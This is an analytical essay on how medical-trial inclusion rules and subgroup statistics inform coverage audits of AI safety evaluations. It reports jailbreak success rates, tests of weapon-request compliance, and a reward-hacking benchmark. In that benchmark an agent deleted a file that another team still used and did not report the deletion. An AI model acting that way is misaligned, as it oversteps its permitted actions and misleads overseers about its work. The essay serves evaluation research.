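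In January 2025, the Trump administration ordered agencies to end diversity programmes and remove material that promoted what it called gender ideology. The FDA took down the draft along with other pages. An organisation of doctors sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia over the removal of health information. In *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), the judge noted that the missing pages included advice on enrolling women and underrepresented groups in trials. On 11 February, the judge ordered the agencies to restore, by the end of that day, the pages the doctors had listed.

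In July, the same judge ruled that the government's instructions for removing the pages were unlawful. The government didn't appeal in time, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*, and by December 2025 the agencies had nearly finished reviewing the 222 pages the plaintiffs had flagged. The judge didn't rule on the disclaimers the agencies had added to restored pages, because he found the plaintiffs had no standing to challenge them.

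The draft on diversity action plans is back on the FDA's website under one of these disclaimers. The banner says that a court order requires the department to restore the page, and adds, "This page does not reflect reality". In August 2026, more than a year after the deadline for the final version, the page still called the guidance a draft that was "Not for implementation". The court order didn't require the FDA to finish the guidance, so Congress's requirement remained law but had not taken effect.

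In December 2025, the FDA reissued its draft guidance, *Study of Sex Differences in the Clinical Evaluation of Medical Products* (2025). Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA revises guidance on studying sex differences, removing gender references* that the agency removed language about gender, diversity and intersex traits but kept advice on recruiting more women and estimating a treatment's effects in each sex. The draft isn't binding. It will replace the July 1993 guideline when the FDA finalises it.

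### What carries over to AI

A regulator who wants better coverage should probably ask for separate results as well as more varied tests. American researchers enrolled many women and then often published a single result for all participants. An AI developer could similarly add Swahili prompts to a large English test set and report only the pooled score. Requiring developers to publish each group's result with its margin of error would prevent this, and a standard form would make the results easier to compare.

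Medicine's reporting habits haven't fully carried over even to medical AI. More than 98 percent of the randomised trials from 2015 and 2019 in the survey of general medical journals reported participants' sex. In *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies*, only 122 of 268 studies did. Some of the others may have used old collections of eye images that came without that information.

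Exemptions and enforcement need as much attention as the main rule. An AI law could let developers skip a test when they have strong evidence that a system behaves the same way in both conditions, as NIH does for trials. But someone would have to check that evidence, and the NIH sample shows how easily reviewers can accept a weak justification. Penalties would also work better before release than afterwards, when customers depend on the product. Some proposals for auditing AI systems borrow directly from these medical rules.

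A law should also have a start date that doesn't depend on an agency finishing another document. Technical guidance for AI may need frequent changes, so lawmakers could set a basic reporting duty in the law and let an agency add the details later.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Murthy and colleagues could measure underrepresentation because they had estimates of how many Americans of each race and age developed cancer. There is no similar count of the harms AI systems cause. Developers can estimate how often users raise some subjects, as OpenAI has done for suicidal intent, but they can count only the problems they know how to recognise. A regulator could still require tests in particular languages, but it would often have to guess how many people were at risk.

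Medicine also had fewer groups to cover. NIH's 1994 guideline used two sexes and five broad racial and ethnic categories, and researchers still struggled to report on them. *AIR-BENCH 2024* lists 314 specific risks. Testing each in only 20 languages would mean covering 6,280 combinations, before adding settings or age groups. Developers could not follow a rule requiring good evidence for every combination, so lawmakers would have to choose priorities or make developers explain theirs.

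In other ways, a mandate should be easier to follow in AI than in medicine. Medical researchers have to find willing patients, protect them from harm and wait for the results. An AI developer can often run another thousand prompts within hours without putting any patients at risk. NIH accepts small subgroups because full-sized ones would make trials too large, but that reason is much weaker for automated tests. It still applies somewhat to tests that need expert graders, and more to studies of how chatbots affect people over several months.

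AI systems also need repeat testing more than drugs do, because models change. A drug tested on women in 1995 contains the same active ingredient today, so the results can still be useful. Results for an AI system go out of date much sooner, so an inclusion mandate for AI would have to specify which changes require new tests. The medical laws offer little guidance on that. Their main reward for companies, six extra months without competition, would also be worth much less to an AI developer whose model will be obsolete by the time those months begin.

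## The dispute over subgroup analysis and its lessons for safety scores

A subgroup analysis estimates a treatment's effect in part of the study population, such as women or people over 75. Many doctors want these analyses because their patients differ from one another, but statisticians have long warned that small groups can produce unusual results by chance. Publishing a separate result for every group would therefore give doctors more information, but some of it would be misleading. Splitting a safety score by language or type of harm creates the same problem.

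### Aspirin and star signs

The sceptics' favourite example comes from ISIS-2, a trial that enrolled 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks between 1985 and 1987. Half received aspirin for a month and half received dummy tablets. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group's *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988) counted deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease over five weeks and, as a warning to readers, divided them by the patients' star signs:

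| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with dummy tablets | Change in the odds of death with aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 | 9% higher |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 | 28% lower |
| Everyone | 804 | 1,016 | 23% lower |

Peto (2011) explains in *Current misconception 3* that the researchers got this result by calculating aspirin's effect for each of the 12 star signs and combining the least promising ones. At the other extreme, aspirin seemed to halve deaths among Capricorns. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, editors at the *Lancet* had wanted a table of subgroups, and the researchers agreed only if its first line showed star signs.

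Nobody would withhold aspirin from a patient for being a Libra, but other subgroup results in the same trial were easier to believe. Aspirin seemed not to help people with diabetes or people who had already had a heart attack, and these differences were about as large as the one for star signs. The result for people with a previous heart attack was implausible, because aspirin clearly reduced further heart attacks in the same patients (38 among 1,454 people, compared with 66 among 1,483).

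Chance findings also tend to change when researchers measure something slightly different. *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, from CTSU, the Oxford unit that coordinated ISIS-2, describes an earlier trial of the heart drug atenolol. The drug's benefit was statistically significant for only one star sign, which was Leo over the first two days and Scorpio over the first week.

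### How many false findings to expect

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. If they make 20 independent comparisons and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one "finding" is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, or 64 percent.

Twenty comparisons is not unusual. Wang, Lagakos and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in Medicine*, describe a trial of calcium and vitamin D in 36,282 women. The trial's researchers ran 60 subgroup analyses, covering four kinds of fracture across 15 characteristics of the women, and warned readers to expect up to three significant results by chance.

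The same thing happens with safety scores. Suppose a chatbot fails on 2 percent of harmful requests in each of 20 languages, and a tester sends 100 requests in each. There is a 27 percent chance that at least one language will show six or more failures, which is at least three times the true rate.

Researchers are more likely to find a false difference between groups when they test each group separately and compare the verdicts. Suppose a drug works equally well in men and women, and a trial with equal numbers of each has an 80 percent chance of detecting the overall benefit. A test on one sex alone has only about a 51 percent chance of detecting it. In about half of such trials, the drug will appear to work in one sex and not the other. Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, simulated trials in which the treatment effect was the same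 in each group and found that separate tests suggested a difference in 7 to 66 percent of them.

An interaction test avoids this mistake by directly testing the difference between the two effects. In the same simulations, its false alarm rate was the expected 5 percent.

### The case for looking at groups

A drug's average result can hide harm to one group, just as a pooled safety score can. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 10 to 8 percent in nine tenths of patients and raises it from 10 to 13 percent in the rest. The overall rate falls to 8.5 percent, so researchers who report only that figure would recommend the drug to everyone.

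Rothwell (2005), in *Subgroup analysis in randomised controlled trials*, argues that subgroups matter when patients face very different risks, when doctors have practical questions about when to treat, or when they doubt that a treatment helps a particular group, such as elderly people. *A subversive view of subsets*, by a self-described dissident clinician, accepts that statisticians have good reasons for caution but argues that few trials are large enough to settle how patients differ. Doctors still have to treat those patients, so suggestive evidence may be the best available.

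ISIS-2 contains a subgroup result that held up. Half of its patients received streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, and the researchers had planned in advance to check whether it worked better when given sooner. Streptokinase cut the odds of death by 35 percent in patients treated within four hours of the first pain and by 16 percent in those treated after 5 to 12 hours. The combined results of six trials showed a similar pattern.

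Large differences between demographic groups seem to be less common. *Inclusion of women in clinical trials* (Berlin and Ellenberg, 2009) says that treatments rarely help one group and harm another, and that other data have generally not supported the occasional reports of this. It does mention a heart failure drug that appeared to work in African Americans but not in white patients. That result remains controversial, though several studies support it.

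Small samples also support the advocates' case. As Wang and colleagues point out, many trials are too small to detect a difference between groups, so finding none doesn't show that the overall result applies to everyone. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that such tests can create a false sense of consistency. A developer who compares 100 English prompts with 100 Swahili ones and finds "no significant difference" may have learned very little.

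Part of the disagreement is about which mistake is worse. The ISIS-2 researchers estimated that giving streptokinase to people it can't help might cause one or two deaths per thousand patients, while withholding both streptokinase and aspirin from people they could help would cause about 50. Given that difference, it makes sense to assume that a treatment works in every group until strong evidence shows otherwise.

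In AI safety, by contrast, missing a real fault usually does more harm than raising a false alarm. A false alarm about Swahili leads to some extra testing, and perhaps some needless refusals if the developer reacts too quickly. A missed fault can leave people with dangerous advice for as long as the model is in use. Subgroup differences are also more plausible in AI, since experiments have repeatedly found that models behave worse outside English and when they use tools. A safety tester should therefore investigate a suspicious subgroup result more readily than a heart specialist would, but be just as slow to announce it as a fact.

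### Why differences are hard to detect

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, calculates how large a trial has to be. Suppose the trial has N people, half of whom get the treatment, with equal numbers of men and women in each half. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much it varies from person to person.

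The treatment's average effect, or main effect, is the difference between two averages, each based on N/2 people. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to luck, is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction is the effect in men minus the effect in women. Calculating it takes four averages, each based on only N/4 people, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The estimate of the interaction is therefore twice as uncertain as the estimate of the main effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so an interaction as large as the main effect needs four times the sample. If the interaction is half as large, its standard error has to be halved again, and the sample has to be 16 times as large. This would be the case for a drug that saves 25 lives per thousand men and 15 per thousand women, where the average effect is 20 and the difference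 is 10.

More generally, if the interaction is r times the main effect, the sample has to grow by a factor of 4/r². When the interaction is one fifth of the main effect, the factor is 100, which matches the simulations by Brookes and colleagues. But if a treatment works only in men, the interaction is twice the average effect and the original sample is large enough. Researchers therefore have a fair chance of noticing a drastic difference but will usually miss a moderate one.

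These factors assume groups of equal size. If one group makes up a tenth of participants, the factors rise from 4 to about 11 and from 16 to about 44.

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, found that a trial with 80 percent power for the main effect has 29 percent power for an interaction of the same size. According to the Columbia post, power falls to 10 percent for an interaction half the size of the main effect. At that power, the few trials that reach significance will overestimate the interaction, on average by a factor of more than three, because only an unusually large estimate can be significant.

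### The quarrel over the 1993 Act

The inclusion law alarmed people who run trials because of this arithmetic. To a statistician, the phrase "valid analysis", which NIH's policy quotes from the Act, sounds like it requires interaction tests. If every trial had to detect such differences reliably, one that needed 1,000 patients for its main question might need 16,000 to compare the sexes, and far more to compare small minority groups. Berlin and Ellenberg write that such a requirement would make trials infeasible.

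In *Inclusion of women and minorities in clinical trials* (1995), Freedman, Simon and other trial specialists at NIH took a middle position. By Berlin and Ellenberg's account, they wanted researchers to compare groups using proper methods, but opposed making a trial large enough to detect a difference between groups unless earlier evidence suggested one. They thought the best way to learn about groups was meta-analysis, which combines the results of many trials. Their position fits NIH's guideline, which doesn't require a valid analysis to have high statistical power.

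Their position made the law workable, but Berlin and Ellenberg point out that it leaves unclear where the earlier evidence would come from, and that there are often too few similar trials to combine.

### What researchers settled on

Wang and colleagues checked how well researchers followed good practice in 97 trials that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2005 and 2006. In 40 of the 59 trials with subgroup analyses, it was unclear whether any of the analyses had been planned in advance, and researchers used interaction tests for every subgroup analysis in only 16. In 15 trials, researchers claimed that a subgroup differed, but they warned about the number of comparisons in only two.

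In its guidelines, the journal now asks researchers to state how many subgroup analyses they planned, how many they added later and how many they are reporting. Researchers should base claims of a difference on interaction tests where possible, and give each group's result with a confidence interval. Planning alone doesn't solve the problem, because 60 planned comparisons produce as many false alarms as 60 improvised ones. Peto would take a single planned subgroup somewhat more seriously than the rest if the researchers also predicted the direction of the difference.

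Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, turned this advice into a questionnaire called ICEMAN. It asks five questions about a claimed difference in a trial:

1. Did the researchers correctly predict its direction?
2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
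4. Did the researchers test only a few characteristics, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the characteristic is a continuous one such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-off points?

The user then rates the claim's credibility from very low (less than a 25 percent chance that the difference is real) to high (more than 75 percent).

The star signs show why the third question isn't enough. An interaction test comparing Libras and Geminis with everyone else, calculated from the published figures, gives a probability of roughly 0.002, which would pass the strictest of ICEMAN's three thresholds, 0.005. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs from 12, and the researchers chose these two after seeing the results. The claim would fail on the first, second and fourth questions.

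ICEMAN's creators acknowledge that its thresholds are arbitrary. They don't know how well its ratings predict which subgroup findings are true, because researchers very rarely try to repeat such findings. The questionnaire also covers only claims that a difference exists. Someone who says that a chatbot is as safe in Swahili as in English is claiming that there is no difference, which requires a different kind of evidence.

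### Partial pooling

Testers can use a small group's result without taking it at face value. The ISIS-2 researchers recommended what statisticians call partial pooling, which combines the group's result with the overall result and gives the overall result more weight when there is little sign of a real difference.

A simple version adds some imaginary prompts to the real ones. Suppose a chatbot fails on 4 percent of prompts across all languages. If x of n Swahili prompts fail, the tester adds k imaginary prompts that fail at the overall rate, m, and calculates

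(x + km) / (n + k).

With k = 100, the tester adds 100 prompts with four failures:

| Swahili results | Failure rate in Swahili alone | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts | Unknown | 4.0% |
| 6 failures in 50 | 12% | 6.7% |
| 60 failures in 500 | 12% | 10.7% |
| 600 failures in 5,000 | 12% | 11.8% |

The imaginary prompts matter less as the number of Swahili prompts grows. The right k depends on how much the true failure rates differ across languages. A k of 100 fits a system whose rates are typically about 2 percentage points from the average. Testers with results from many languages can estimate k by checking whether the rates vary more than chance would explain. For star signs, k should be very large, so that the estimate for every sign is almost the same as the overall result.

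Partial pooling can mislead if the overall rate comes mostly from English. When a tester has reason to expect worse behaviour in languages with little training data, pooling Swahili with those languages makes more sense. If the average failure rate in those languages is 9 percent, the Swahili estimate from 50 prompts becomes 10 percent instead of 6.7.

The 4 percent in the first row of the table is a guess based on other languages. A developer who published it without saying so would make an untested cell look tested.

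### Choosing the splits and the number of items

Before testing, a developer should publish a short list of the groups it will report separately. Good candidates are groups for which earlier experiments suggest worse behaviour, groups with many users, and groups involving harms so severe that even a few failures matter. The list might include self-harm advice in Swahili and requests for weapons help when a model has tools, and it should predict which condition will produce worse behaviour. The developer can still examine other groups, but should label those findings as exploratory.

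The number of items depends on the claim. These figures assume independent items and correct grading. All but the first give an 80 percent chance of reaching the right conclusion at the usual 5 percent threshold:

| Claim | Example | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below a limit | Under 1 percent, with no failures | 300 |
| One language is worse | 6 percent in Swahili, 2 percent in English | 370 in each language |
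| One language is slightly worse | 4 percent in Swahili, 2 percent in English | 1,140 in each language |
| One language is at most 2 points worse | 2 percent in both | 600 in each language |
| An update helped one language less | Failures fall from 10 to 5 percent in English and from 10 to 7.5 percent in Swahili | 3,700 per version in each language |

Comparing two languages is easier than detecting an interaction in medicine because it involves two averages instead of four. The last claim is a true interaction and needs by far the most items. Sending both versions of the model the same prompts would reduce the number of items needed, since some prompts are harder than others for any version. Making many comparisons increases the number. A common correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons, each one needs about 70 percent more items.

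Small tests often miss failures. Part of the Llama 3.1 8B probe used 25 prompts per language. If a model fails 6 percent of the time in a language, a test of that size would find no failures 21 percent of the time.

AI testers can remedy this by repeating the test, which medical researchers can seldom do. In the example with 20 languages, a tester could flag any language with four or more failures in 100 prompts. That would flag about three of the 20 by mistake, but it would catch 86 percent of languages with a true failure rate of 6 percent. The tester would then send 400 new prompts in each flagged language. A language with a 2 percent failure rate should produce about eight failures and one with a 6 percent rate about 24, so the tester would rarely confuse them. The published rate should come from the new prompts alone, because the tester picked these languages for their high failure counts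 in the first set.

### Pooling and reporting uncertain cells

Testers can reasonably pool cells when they expect similar behaviour and would respond to a failure in the same way, as they might for several kinds of fraud in one language. A non-significant difference between cells is not a good reason to pool them. If a chatbot fails on 2 of 100 English prompts and 6 of 100 Swahili ones, the difference isn't significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval for it runs from a failure rate about 2 points lower in Swahili to one about 11 points higher. Anyone who claims that the languages are equally safe should name the largest gap the developer would accept and show that the whole interval lies below it.

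Developers should publish a cell's result even when it has too few items for a firm conclusion. NIH similarly advises researchers to report each group's effect separately with its confidence interval. For the smallest Swahili test in the pooling example, a useful entry would read: "6 failures in 50 prompts (12 percent, 95 percent interval 5 to 24). Partially pooled estimate 6.7 percent, using the average for all languages. Planned in advance. Graded by two Swahili speakers." Readers can then see how little evidence there is and recalculate the pooled estimate with a different average. Leaving the cell blank would hide a possible problem, while printing only "12 percent" would make the failure rate look more certain than it is.

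### Cheap prompts and expensive items

A developer can generate thousands of prompts in an afternoon, but many of them may repeat the same few ideas. Suppose a test has 30 scenarios with ten wordings each, for 300 prompts in total. If the results for any two wordings of a scenario have a correlation of ρ, the test gives about as much information as 300/(1 + 9ρ) independent prompts. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 55. Adding ten more wordings of each scenario would double the number of prompts but raise that figure only to 57. Adding 30 new scenarios with ten wordings each would raise it to 109, but someone who knows the language and the harm has to write them.

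Grading also takes time. A test of ten harms in 20 languages, with 300 items in each cell, produces 60,000 replies. At five minutes each, experts or native speakers would need 5,000 hours to read them all. Most developers would use an AI grader for the bulk of the replies and have people read only those in the cells on the published list, those the grader flags and a random sample of those it passes.

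The random sample matters because extra prompts can't correct a grader's bias. If an AI grader misses half of the harmful replies in Swahili and none in English, a model that fails 6 percent of the time in both languages will seem to fail half as often in Swahili. About 3 percent of the Swahili replies the grader passed would be harmful, so a Swahili speaker who read a random 200 of them should find about six.

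## Ways to audit coverage

A coverage audit compares a safety claim with the tests behind it and lists the harms, users and settings that the tests missed. Developers, customers, regulators and outside researchers can all do one without running new tests. A customer can use the audit to see which parts of a claim have evidence, and a developer can use it to choose the next test, but it can't establish that a system is safe.

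Pieces of this procedure already exist in AI research, company policies and medicine. The table separates them from what would be new.

| Step | What already exists | New proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim | Some evaluators state the limits of their results | Rewrite every claim to name the system, harms, users and setting |
| 2. List the harms | Harm taxonomies, incident databases, red-teaming | Combine several lists and record who supplied each harm |
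| 3. Weight the cells | Formulas for exposure and severity | Keep severe harms on a separate list, however rare they seem |
| 4. Grade the evidence | Checklists for benchmarks, scales for reports | Grade each cell separately |
| 5. Explain the gaps | Exemption rules in medical trials | Give a written reason for every empty cell |
| 6. State what remains unknown | Statistical bounds | Print a bound or "not tested" beside the main claim |
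| 7. Set a renewal date | Periodic reviews of company policies | Give every result an expiry date |

### Fixing the claim

The auditor first writes down which version of which system the claim covers, and for which harms, users and settings. A test's name can be a poor guide to what it measures. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a "Safety Index" that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up under common attacks.

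The company calls the index a first step. Its launch article mentions recent incidents in which models caused harm while pursuing a goal someone had given them. A test of refusals could easily miss that behaviour, and a buyer who sees only a model's place on a "Safety Index" may not realise this. An auditor would replace "safe" with "refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones".

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a better example of a limited claim. The institute tested whether OpenAI's models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, could break into a simulated company network. The abstract warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. Readers can therefore treat the results as evidence of what the models can do, and look elsewhere for evidence about the public product.

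### Listing the harms

An auditor who uses only one harm taxonomy will repeat its omissions. The auditor can build a better list of harms by combining at least two taxonomies from different kinds of authors, adding cases from incident databases, and then asking people who use the system or are affected by it what is missing.

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad separates searching for failures within a known list of harms from extending that list, two activities that testers often combine. Automated tools do the first quickly and cheaply. The second usually takes someone who knows a place or community where the missing harm occurs. Gaikwad would judge testers on both, and measure the second by how fast they find categories of harm that nobody had catalogued. Testers could inflate that rate by splitting old categories into smaller ones, so an auditor should count a new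 category only if a second team agrees that it is distinct.

Gaikwad supports this argument with the history of cryptography. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems mainly by their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, mistakes in use and criminals exploiting human procedures. Other researchers later showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by timing a computer's calculations or measuring its power use. Gaikwad credits these discoveries to people from outside the original community. That may be too simple, since leading cryptography conferences published papers on timing attacks and deliberately induced hardware faults. Anderson's survey is the stronger example because he found the problem by looking at real fraud.

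People can also disagree about whether a reply is harmful. Yu and colleagues describe a study in which men rated the same AI replies as less toxic than women did. If an auditor records only the majority's view, the result may omit the views of the people most exposed to a harm. The list should therefore show who proposed each harm and who disagreed.

### Weighting the cells

An auditor can't examine every cell with equal care, so Yu and colleagues' method of weighting failure rates by frequency and severity can help set priorities.

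They also apply the same method to copyright. In one benchmark, jailbreaks got GPT-4 Turbo to infringe copyright about 0.6 percent of the time, which they round to 1 percent. About 1 percent of real queries are jailbreak attempts, and perhaps one infringement in 1,000 leads to a lawsuit. A service that handles 10,000 queries a day would then face about one lawsuit every three years. With a typical award of about $32,000, the expected cost is roughly $10,000 a year.

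However, the typical award of $32,000 understates the average, because it is a midpoint on a logarithmic scale and the largest awards run to millions. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the average is about 13 times the midpoint, and the expected cost rises above $100,000 a year. Yu and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration, but the same problem would affect estimates of deaths or injuries. A few very large harms can make up most of the average, and they are also the hardest to estimate. This is the reason for keeping severe harms on a separate list, where a low guess about frequency can't push them to the bottom.

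### Grading the evidence

The scale from 0 to 3 that Reuel and colleagues used for developers' reports measures how much detail a report contains. An auditor could adapt it to grade the evidence in a cell:

| Grade | Evidence in the cell |
|---|---|
| 0 | No published test |
| 1 | A mention of a test, with no usable result |
| 2 | A result, but with few items, unchecked grading or unrealistic prompts |
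| 3 | Realistic items, checked grading and a margin of error, for the version in use |

In a coverage table, each cell for a dangerous ability needs two results. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should report what a model can do before they add safeguards and how well the safeguards then work. To illustrate, they gave four models questions about hazardous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a weapon.

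| Model | Correct answers on hazardous chemistry | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous on the knowledge test alone. If only the compliance test is reported, o1 looks much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, although anyone who got past o1's safeguards would have a more knowledgeable assistant. These models are now old, and Bowen and colleagues had to test the public versions because they had no access to versions without safeguards, but the reason for reporting both results still applies. A cell with only one of them should score no higher than 2.

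### Explaining gaps and setting an expiry date

For each empty cell, the auditor records why nobody tested it. Some reasons justify the gap. A text-only product can't produce harmful audio, and a developer that sends every Swahili user who mentions self-harm to a local helpline may not need to test the model's own replies. Strong evidence that the model behaves the same way in two cells can also justify leaving one untested, if somebody has checked it. The lack of a benchmark explains a gap but doesn't justify it, and the auditor should record that reason as "We had no benchmark."

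If use of the system is well measured, the auditor can then use the remaining evidence to give a range for the overall failure rate, along with any assumptions. Otherwise, the auditor will usually give a list of cells marked "not tested". The developer should print the range or list next to the claim, because few readers will open an appendix.

Results also need an expiry date. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists periodic updates among the features that developers' policies share. But a company can revise its policy every year and still rely on old test results. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the date of each test, the model's settings, the system prompt and the version of any AI grader, which would let an auditor see when something has changed.

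An audit could reasonably treat a result as expired when the developer changes the model, system prompt or tools, or after three months if the model runs on the developer's own servers. The three-month limit is a judgment, but a long limit would be hard to defend because a third of one hosted model's TruthfulQA results changed within two months. An expired result would drop by one grade and stay visible, since old evidence is usually better than none.

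### Checklists, indexes and safety cases

The most detailed existing tool is the checklist by Yu and colleagues, which turns ten recommendations into 37 items. They fall into three groups:

- Coverage: documenting blind spots, looking for new risks, and treating known machine-learning problems as safety problems.
- Risk: comparing test results with real use, justifying severity levels, and reporting uncertainty.
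- Measurement: defining each harm, recording versions, using realistic scenarios, and revising the test with help from the people affected.

An auditor marks each item as addressed, partly addressed or not addressed. When Yu and colleagues tried this on *AIR-BENCH 2024*, the benchmark fully addressed 7 items, partly addressed 15 and did not address 15. It did well on documenting which risks it covers and whose rules define them, and its AI grader agreed well with human graders. But it reported refusal rates without confidence intervals, used no long conversations and didn't involve affected communities.

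A total of 7 out of 37 makes a careful benchmark look poor, and the items aren't equally important. A missing confidence interval is easy to add, while adding a missing harm may take months. The list of marks is therefore more useful than the total. The checklist also assesses a benchmark rather than the claims based on it, so a developer could choose a benchmark with excellent marks and still make a claim about a language it doesn't include.

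Gaikwad proposes that anyone who releases a benchmark should state which languages, legal systems and settings it represents and which it leaves out. This would cost almost nothing. Gaikwad also wants coverage to be a standing requirement for new benchmarks, with a permanent budget for evaluators outside Western countries.

Transparency indexes score companies instead of benchmarks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators, but Reuel and colleagues point out that it checks risk evaluations only in broad terms, such as whether a developer reported any evaluation of unintentional harm. A developer that tested in one language could get the same credit on such an indicator as one that tested in twenty.

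Some developers and regulators are interested in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case has to connect its evidence to a claim, so a coverage matrix fits naturally in one. But a safety case can be persuasive and still cover only a narrow list of harms. Yu and colleagues also cite a warning that safety cases can't replace estimates of how likely and how severe a harm is.

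All these tools depend on someone running the tests and making the results easy to find. Kaiyom and colleagues observed in 2024 that nothing ensured major models were tested on the available safety benchmarks. They also criticised the UK institute for publishing results on five unnamed models, because outsiders couldn't place the results in any matrix. Reuel and colleagues call for shared infrastructure to collect third-party results. They would also require developers to disclose what outsiders can't measure.

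### Rules borrowed from medical trials

Three proposed rules, based on experience with medical trials, would make audits harder to ignore. No AI law discussed so far contains them.

A developer shouldn't be able to leave a severe harm untested because of cost alone, just as NIH-funded researchers can't cite cost to exclude women. But it should be able to restrict the product instead. A company that can't afford to test its chatbot's advice on self-harm in Swahili could block such advice and refer users to a clinic, or not offer the service in Swahili. The rule would apply only to the separate list of severe harms, because developers couldn't follow it if it covered every cell.

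Developers should also have to publish a result for each group they include, with its margin of error. Otherwise they could follow a rule about inclusion but report only a single pooled score, as many medical researchers did.

Finally, governments or foundations could pay for the first good tests of neglected harms. The American reward for testing drugs in children was largest for drugs that sold well to adults, and many of the results never appeared in journals. To avoid both problems with AI tests, the funder could set the payment by how many people a harm may affect and how badly, and pay only after the results are public, whether or not they show a fault. Gaikwad's permanent budget for outside evaluators could supply some of the money.

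### An audit of the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, is a good subject for a trial audit because Gray Swan publishes more about its coverage than most developers publish about theirs. Gray Swan, a security company, helped run Anthropic's jailbreak bounty and also ranks Anthropic's models on the tracker. It publishes a policy on its independence.

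The tracker described in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) has 17 benchmarks, nine risk areas and 78 model reports. The claim to audit, taken from the headline, is that safety gaps between models are wide and that open models, which anyone can download, fared worst. The claim in the article's summary is narrower and concerns how models behave as autonomous agents.

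The auditor next compares Gray Swan's nine risk areas with those in the EU's code of practice. Gray Swan's four catastrophic areas are chemical risks, biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's code also lists hacking and radiological and nuclear weapons. Gray Swan has a general "security" area, which may include some hacking, but no area labelled nuclear or radiological. Deskilling isn't a named area either, though it could fall under "human–AI interaction".

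An auditor can build part of the matrix from the tracker's front page, which is all many readers will see. The page shows three results for each of the four newest models. Lower percentages are better.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking | Results in full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9 |
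| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Not shown | Not shown | 18.6% | 8 |
| Models tested, out of 78 | 54 | 54 | 20 | |

The weapons tests cover 69 percent of the models with reports, and the reward-hacking test covers 26 percent. Gray Swan writes that its researchers run each new release on the benchmarks, but the number of results varies even between two OpenAI models released on the same day. If every result comes from a different benchmark, the four newest models have 41 of a possible 68. There may be good reasons for the gaps, since some benchmarks may not suit every model and running agents is expensive. An auditor would ask Gray Swan to publish a reason beside each gap.

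Gemini 4 Hydrogen's three results are for reward hacking, sycophancy and dark patterns (tricks that steer users against their own interests). The other three models all have weapons results in the first two places, so Hydrogen probably has none. Hydrogen and Neon both come from Google DeepMind, but their reward-hacking rates differ by a factor of more than two, so a buyer shouldn't assume that Hydrogen would score like Neon.

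The weapons percentages are the chance that a jailbreak works in one attempt, so resisting 98.6 percent of attempts doesn't mean a model would stop a determined attacker. At a success rate of 1.4 percent per attempt, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 50 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and a successful jailbreak may not produce useful instructions.

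Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test for reward hacking, defined here as cheating to complete an ordinary task. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

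Each model's score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a low score can hide a consistent fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent could mean that it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others. In that case, if the scenarios were a random sample of agent tasks, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of tasks where this test would detect cheating would be about 18 percent. But Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so they are not a random sample. This cell gets a provisional 2 because the front page gives a result but no margin of error.

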